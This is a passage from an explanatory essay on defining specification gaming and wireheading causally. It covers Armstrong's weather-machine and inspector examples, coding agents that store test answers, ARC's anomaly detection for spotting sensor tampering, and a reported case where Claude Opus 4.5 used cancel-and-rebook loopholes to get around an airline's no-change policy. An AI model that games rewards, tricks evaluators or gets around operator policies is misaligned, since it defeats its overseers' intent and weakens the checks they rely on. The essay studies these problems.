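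The main theorem leaves several possibilities open, and the first is that ordinary training produces an honest agent anyway. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the proof uses the stronger assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A strategy can score behaviour alone and still tend to find one kind of network before another, because some networks are easier to reach by small adjustments. If developers knew that honest networks were easier to find, the theorem would not apply. They don't currently know this, and the tendency could equally favour simulators.

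The theorem also doesn't cover feedback that depends on what happens inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues list as future work. Beigi and colleagues offer some evidence that a network's internal activity contains useful information. In their coding model, they found directions that correspond to judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and seeing how it could pass without solving the task. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's ability to write code when no evaluator was involved, but it also increased ordinary failures. The researchers located the directions using the model's answers to questions, as graded by other language models, so their method is still some way from directly reading what a network believes.

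Finally, a latent variable can become observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, developers can sometimes collect better measurements, such as readings from a sunshine recorder at the weather station, and reward the agent for agreeing with them. Friedl and colleagues doubt this will ever be possible for every fact people want to ask about.

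## How the designer's intent returns with the choice of target variable

In every test so far, somebody had chosen the target variable, even when nobody could observe it. The developers of the AI weather reporter could not see whether the sun was shining, but they knew they wanted to hear about sunshine. The main objection to causal-path definitions is that whether a behavior counts as specification gaming depends mostly on this choice. The usual definition refers to an intended outcome. The causal version replaces it with a variable called T, and critics can say that T is just the intended outcome under another name.

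### Why nothing in the system fixes the target

The objection is a short argument:

1. Whether an act counts as gaming depends on which variable is the target.
2. Nothing in the agent, its environment or its reward function determines which variable that is.
3. So the target comes from what the designer wanted.

Premise 1 is easy to check with the four patches. Patch B stores eight answers and repairs nothing. Its direct effect is 8 if T is the number of behaviours the program performs, but 0 if T is the number of tests passed. Some parts of the causal framework, such as the test for an instrumental control incentive, work without a target. But that test finds an incentive on both an honest agent's repairs and a cheating agent's stored answers, and only T determines which of these routes is intended and which is the bypass.

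Premise 2 needs more defence, because the system itself might seem to determine the target. If the agent's own goal determined it, T would be R, because training pushes the agent towards whatever raises R. The environment contains every variable between the decision and the reward, and no physical property marks one of them as the target. The reward function determines only what earns reward. The idealised agent of Cohen and colleagues could not work out from its rewards what those rewards were meant to indicate, and an outside observer with only the same records could not either.

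*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes designers who invite a person to test their AI and to press a button if it seems to behave well. The AI's reward depends only on the button, and it tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away. The AI is now doing exactly what they want. Its software and behaviour are the same in both versions, but the change in what the designers want changes the target from good behaviour to the button.

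Tom Everitt, whose work on incentives supplied many of the definitions above, asked in a comment whether this resembles the stance-dependency of agents. Armstrong agreed that it does to some extent and pointed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom something is an agent to the extent that an observer can predict it well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Some ascriptions predict better than others, so the choice between them is not arbitrary. Predicting the AI's behaviour cannot settle the choice of target variable in the same way, because the AI tricks the tester whether or not the designers want the button pressed. Evidence about T therefore has to come from the designers.

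People are a partial exception to premise 2, because they have wishes about their own behaviour. Another commenter argued that a heroin addict is getting what he wants, and that this looks like wireheading only if his values are judged by another standard, such as evolution's. Armstrong replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to take heroin, and that he had himself done things while knowing before, during and after that he didn't want to do them. People in these cases fail by their own standards. Perhaps an AI system could too, but its standards would have to be readable, and they might not match the designer's.

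### The weather machine

In a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. The things it might do are easier to compare on a chain of causes:

pressure of the atmosphere → pressure around the barometers → barometer readings → what people report → signal on a wire → reward counter

Armstrong considers it clear wireheading if the AI rewrites the counter, changes the signal on the wire, or threatens the people who decide what signal to send. He says the same of an AI that takes over all the world's barometers and sets them to high readings, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in extra air. He hesitates over an AI that fills the atmosphere with CO₂, and concludes that this is a failure of alignment but not wireheading.

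Under the route definition, an act is gaming if it enters the causal chain after the target, because the reward would then rise even if the target stayed at its baseline. An act that enters at or before the target is not gaming. The table adds the amount of ordinary air as a target. This comes before atmospheric pressure in the chain, and both ordinary air and added CO₂ contribute to that pressure.

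| What the AI does | T = reward counter | T = barometer readings | T = pressure around the barometers | T = pressure of the atmosphere | T = amount of ordinary air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the counter, changes the signal or threatens the people | passes | gaming | gaming | gaming | gaming |
| Sets the barometers to high readings | passes | passes | gaming | gaming | gaming |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer | passes | passes | passes | gaming | gaming |
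| Fills the atmosphere with CO₂ | passes | passes | passes | passes | gaming |
| Builds a dome around the planet and pumps in ordinary air | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

When T is the reward counter, holding the target at its baseline also holds the reward at its baseline, so every direct effect is 0 and nothing counts as gaming. In each column to the right, one more row counts as gaming. Armstrong's judgements match the column where T is atmospheric pressure. CO₂ does not count as gaming in that column because it does raise the pressure, although nobody would want the result. It meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, so it would be specification gaming under the general definition.

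Armstrong suggests that the real goal might be higher pressure so that people enjoy better weather. But good weather is an effect of pressure and has no arrow into the reward, so a route definition with good weather as T would count every act in the table as gaming, including the dome around the planet. This problem arises when a reward measures a cause of the target, and the designer would have to use the total effect instead.

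T could also be everything the designer cares about. Suppose the AI raises the pressure with ordinary air and the weather improves, but the noise of its pumps keeps a town awake and the designer decides the improvement wasn't worth it. The reward has risen and T has fallen, so by this definition the AI has gamed its specification. With this T, any rewarded result that the designer regrets counts as gaming, and the term no longer distinguishes an exploit from a bad plan.

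### Domes that grow

Armstrong also considers domes that grow and merge until one covers the planet. Small domes are clearly wireheading and the planetary dome clearly isn't, so some cases in between must be ambiguous.

A graded measure works better here than a yes-or-no definition. Suppose the air inside the domes is 10 units above normal pressure, the air outside is unchanged and every barometer is under a dome. The reward is the average barometer reading, which rises by 10. Let T be the average pressure of the atmosphere at ground level, and write each reading as T plus the amount by which the pressure there exceeds T. If the domes cover a share s of the planet's surface, T rises by 10s. Holding T at its baseline leaves a direct effect of 10(1 − s), which falls linearly from nearly 10 for tiny domes to 0 for the planetary dome.

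But the designer still has to decide what to average over. Suppose the domes cover a tenth of the surface and nine-tenths of the people. If T is the average over the surface, the direct effect is 9 of the 10 units, so the AI has mostly gamed its reward. If T is the average over people, the direct effect is 1, and the AI has mostly done its job. (An average also doesn't strictly cause the values that make it up, so writing the reading in this way is itself a modelling choice.)

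A commenter on Armstrong's post disputed that the growing domes raise a problem of this kind. The commenter argued that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, because it would want either small domes around the barometers or one large dome. The commenter may be right about what an AI would choose to build, but an AI that wanted one large dome and ran out of materials would leave a medium-sized one, and people would still have to decide how to classify it.

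### Other judgements in the diagram

Someone also has to choose which variables the diagram includes. The table has its last column only because the diagram includes the composition of the air. If the diagram had a single node for pressure, no choice of T could make CO₂ a bypass. Armstrong notices a similar effect in a rival definition, which treats wireheading as a divergence between a true utility and a substitute calculated from a model of the world. If the model doesn't describe the gases in the air in enough detail, air full of CO₂ satisfies the AI's goal.

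Merging variables can have the same effect. If the coding agent's developers had drawn one node for "gives the right output on the tested inputs" instead of separate nodes for T and S, stored answers and repairs would both raise it, and all four patches would have a direct effect of 0. T is separate from S because it counts only what the program *truly* does, and "truly" reflects the developers' interest in inputs that no test contains.

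The definition also doesn't cover how the agent reaches the target. If a coding agent copied all eight repairs from a competitor's private code, the program would perform all ten behaviours and the direct effect would be 0. Developers who object to the copying are objecting to the path from D to T, and they would have to state that objection separately from the definition.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a real disagreement of this kind. In the benchmark τ2-bench, the model acted as a customer-service agent for an airline. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark counted refusal as the correct response to such requests. The policy also let passengers change cabin class and allowed flight changes on other fares, so the model upgraded the passenger, changed the flight and sometimes downgraded the ticket afterwards. In other cases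 it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Its written reasoning included sympathy for customers, such as one who had to travel after a death in the family.

The model's benchmark score fell as a result, so it was not gaming the score. It got around the policy, and whether that counts as gaming depends on the target. The model succeeded if the target is a solution to the customer's problem within the rules, but it found a bypass if the target is that passengers on the cheapest fare can't change their flights. Anthropic's system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. In its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic praised the behaviour as creative problem solving and added that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification,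 the model stopped using the loopholes.

Finally, the direct effect depends on the baseline, which someone has to choose. Patch B, the pure cheat, had a direct effect of 8 compared with an untouched program but 0 compared with an honest patch.

### Whose target it is

In the airline case, "the designer's intent" could mean the wishes of at least four parties: the airline, the customer, the people who wrote the benchmark and Anthropic. They can all agree on what the model did and still choose different variables as T.

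Miller and colleagues make a similar point about people. They note that in ordinary use the labels often carry a moral judgement that gaming is bad and improvement is good, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. They cite Ziewitz (2019), a case study of how people come to regard search engine optimisation as ethical or unethical, and Burrell and colleagues (2019), who argue that gaming can be a way for individuals to exercise control over a rule applied to them. Such control can be legitimate even if the formal definition counts it as gaming.

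In the hiring example, an applicant who adds open-source work in the skill-first world is gaming relative to engineering skill, the target the company chose. The company also chose a score that only correlates with skill. The applicant might reply that she is a good engineer with no time for unpaid work, and that the extra contributions just correct an unfair score. In the causal model, the extra contributions don't change her skill, but it doesn't follow that she did anything wrong.

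The inspector in Armstrong's example is in the opposite position. Relative to the designers' target, the AI is not wireheading when it tricks the inspector. But the inspector's job is to find out whether the AI behaves well, and relative to that purpose the trick is as much a bypass as it was in the original version. A regulator who used the designers' choice of T would find no gaming to report.

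### Naming a narrow measurement channel

A definition can depend less on T if it describes what the agent tampers with. Armstrong objects to what he calls the "prescriptivist" approach, in which a researcher draws a specific causal diagram and defines wireheading as a particular violation of it. He says that such definitions, including some of his own, are correct for the cases they cover but miss others. Defining wireheading as any divergence between the true goal and a substitute is too broad, because it covers nearly every case of Goodhart's law.

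He proposes instead that an agent wireheads if it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure" an implicit goal, without moving towards the goal, and the channel then stops measuring the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. Barometers, wires and the people who report readings are tiny compared with the atmosphere. Filling the atmosphere with CO₂ doesn't count as wireheading, because it is a change on the same scale as the goal.

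No one has to draw the diagram in advance, but the definition still contains an implicit goal and an intended use. One commenter paraphrased it as tampering with "goal measurement", which still refers to a goal. But comparing sizes reduces how much one has to know about the goal. In the table, rewriting the counter and resetting the barometers are both gaming in each of the last three columns, so people can agree about those acts even if they disagree about whether the goal was the pressure around the barometers, the pressure of the atmosphere or the amount of ordinary air.

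A drawback of the definition is that it leaves out many kinds of specification gaming. Armstrong excludes teaching to the test, because drilling students in skills and facts is what teachers do anyway. He also thinks the boat race is probably not wireheading, because the boat's world is small and hitting targets is part of what the designers wanted it to do. He would be more inclined to call the same behaviour wireheading in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect many different activities. His judgement therefore depends on how much the goal covers rather than on what the goal is.

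Africa and Ting make a related distinction between wireheading and other reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the intended objective poorly. The domes are hard to classify this way. Each barometer correctly measures the air around it, which suggests that the domes are not wireheading. But if the measuring instrument is the worldwide network of barometers, the AI has interfered with it. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what the barometers were for.

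### Naming forbidden routes

Farquhar and colleagues instead use path-specific objectives to specify what the agent must not do. These objectives need no target variable, but the designer still chooses the delicate state, the arrows to keep in the causal diagram, the baseline, and the policy for the agent's later decisions.

Someone other than the designer can make some of these choices. For example, when the law makes a price delicate, legislators have made that choice.

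Still, the choice of forbidden routes reflects what somebody wants. Armstrong reports that working on several other research areas, including methods for limiting an AI's impact and for keeping it open to correction, has increasingly convinced him that they too need at least a partial specification of human values.

A list of prohibitions also leaves open any bypass that nobody listed, as it did for the coding agent that could loosen its tests. If the designer forbids the weather machine to touch the counter, the wire, the people and the barometers, it can still build domes. If T is the pressure of the atmosphere, the direct effect catches the domes even if nobody foresaw them. A designer who can name the target is therefore better protected by doing so than by a long list of prohibitions.

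### Flagging success for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, seems not to require naming a target or a forbidden route. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the example, a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and its users want to distinguish plans that keep the diamond safe from plans that tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears safe.

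The method is to collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and look for an explanation of why the model predicts this, such as the cameras picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear in a new situation, the next step is to check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber has swapped in a fake or doctored the cameras, the picture is the same, but the explanation no longer applies.

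*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the approach, describes the same idea in terms of reward. Researchers look for features of a model's internal activity that explain why it does well on a trusted set of inputs. They then use those features to predict its reward on a new input where it scored highly. If the features explain the score, the model is behaving normally, and if not, they flag it. A coding agent that had always passed tests by repairing programs would be flagged when it passed by storing answers, even though nobody had drawn a node for stored answers in the causal diagram.

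This could also catch causes that designers don't know about. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the example of supervisors who reward flattery without realising that it affects them, so they would never mark it as a bypass. In the paper's tests on "quirky" language models, detectors identified anomalies well on some tasks. These are early results, and ARC says it does not yet have an adequate notion of what an explanation is.

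Even a perfect detector would depend on the designer's intent, because whoever chooses the trusted examples has to find situations in which the diamond really was safe, and so has to know that safety was the goal. ARC allows for some mistakes by setting a bound ε on the share of successes that happened for bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the successes could then be the complete set of good reasons. The method flags a new success if at least one such set fails to explain it.

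Suppose that among a coding agent's trusted patches, 97.5% of the passes came from repairs, 1.5% from installing a well-tested library, and 1% from stored answers that reviewers had missed. The reviewers set ε at 2%, so a set of reasons must account for at least 98% of the passes. Repairs and the library together account for 99%, and repairs and stored answers account for 98.5%. Since the first set omits the stored answers and the second omits the library, the method flags both the cheat and the honest but rare method. If the reviewers lower ε to 1.2%, only sets that include the library qualify, so the method flags only the stored answers. But to know that bad passes make up at most 1.2%, the reviewers need to know which passes are bad.

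ARC regards honest novelty as a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations, a clever new defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the detector may treat it like tampering. AlphaGo's Move 37 raises the same difficulty. As Dharna and colleagues recount, Go players learn to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. A detector that had learned from human games how a win normally comes about might well have flagged it. The concept of specification gaming was supposed to distinguish unusual exploits from unusual successes, and a detector can't do that just by measuring how unusual something is in the data.

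ARC's suggested solution comes closest to defining T without mentioning intent. ARC points out that a single sensor can't pick out one point on a causal path, because everything earlier on the path also makes the sensor fire. With two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, one can look for the nearest point where their causal histories meet. The histories meet at "the diamond is safe" if nobody tries to steal the diamond or if the AI stops a thief, but not if a robber doctors both sensors. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it knows more about how its explanations would work.

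On the weather machine, one might pair the barometers with aircraft altimeters, which infer height from air pressure. Their nearest common cause is atmospheric pressure, so putting small domes around the barometers would count as gaming, but adding CO₂ would not. If one pairs the barometers with oxygen meters instead, the nearest common cause is the amount of ordinary air, and adding CO₂ counts as gaming too. The target now follows from the sensors, but the designer still has to choose the sensors. That choice is probably easier than naming T, because designers often find it simpler to list several things that should all go up when the work goes well than to say what those things have in common.

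### When the target is fixed in advance

All of these methods still depend on the designer's intent, although each needs the designer to say something different about it. The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the definition is useless. Once the developers have said that T is the number of required behaviours the program performs, other people can compute the direct effect of a patch and get the same answer, without sharing the developers' wishes or asking them about each patch.

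The diagram also lets two people who disagree identify which part of it they dispute, and some parts are matters of fact. Under the divergence test, they can argue about little except whether the outcome was intended.

| Disagreement | Where it lies | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Does open-source work make people better engineers? | The arrow from the work to skill | An experiment on applicants |
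| Does the patch contain stored answers? | The value of S | Reading the patch |
| Should one compare the patch with an untouched program or an honest repair? | The baseline d0 | Agreement before anyone sees the patch |
| Does CO₂ count as a way to raise the pressure? | The choice of T | A statement from the designers |

Only the last two depend on what somebody wants. The hiring company in Miller and colleagues' example could have argued for years about whether applicants were cheating, even though part of the disagreement was about a causal arrow, which the company could test.

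All of this requires the designers to choose T before they see what the agent does. If they choose it afterwards, they can decide whether the agent was gaming by moving T away from the reward or towards it. When the weather machine resets the barometers, they can say that they meant the air around the barometers. When it builds domes, they can say that they meant the whole atmosphere, and when it pumps out CO₂, they can say that they meant air fit to breathe. Each correction is reasonable, but if T can always move, no behaviour could ever show that a claim of gaming was mistaken.

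A written task fixes T well enough when it names an outcome that somebody can check separately from the reward. The list of ten required behaviours and the task description in *ImpossibleBench* both do this. A held-out measure also fixes T well enough. Beigi and colleagues kept a complete test suite out of training, and one can dispute how well that suite measures a program's correctness, but not the results it recorded. The quality of the measure still matters, as the summaries scored by shared wording showed.

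In the boat race, the target was chosen after the circling had been observed. Net progress along the course neatly separates the honest boat from the circling one, but it is a natural choice mainly for someone who has already watched a boat go in circles. Checking a proposed target against an honest run rules out laps as the target, but it doesn't rule out every convenient choice, because several targets may classify the honest boat as not gaming and still classify other boats differently.

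A drawback of fixing T in advance is that designers must foresee which outcome they want, although they don't have to foresee how an agent will cheat, since the direct effect measures every bypass in the diagram. Suppose the weather machine's written task was to raise the pressure of the atmosphere. The CO₂ then doesn't count as gaming, and the definition misses the kind of surprise that led people to study specification gaming. The designers can exclude CO₂ from the target before the next run, much as Anthropic reworded the airline's policy, but applying the new target to the old run shows only that they disliked the result, which they already knew.
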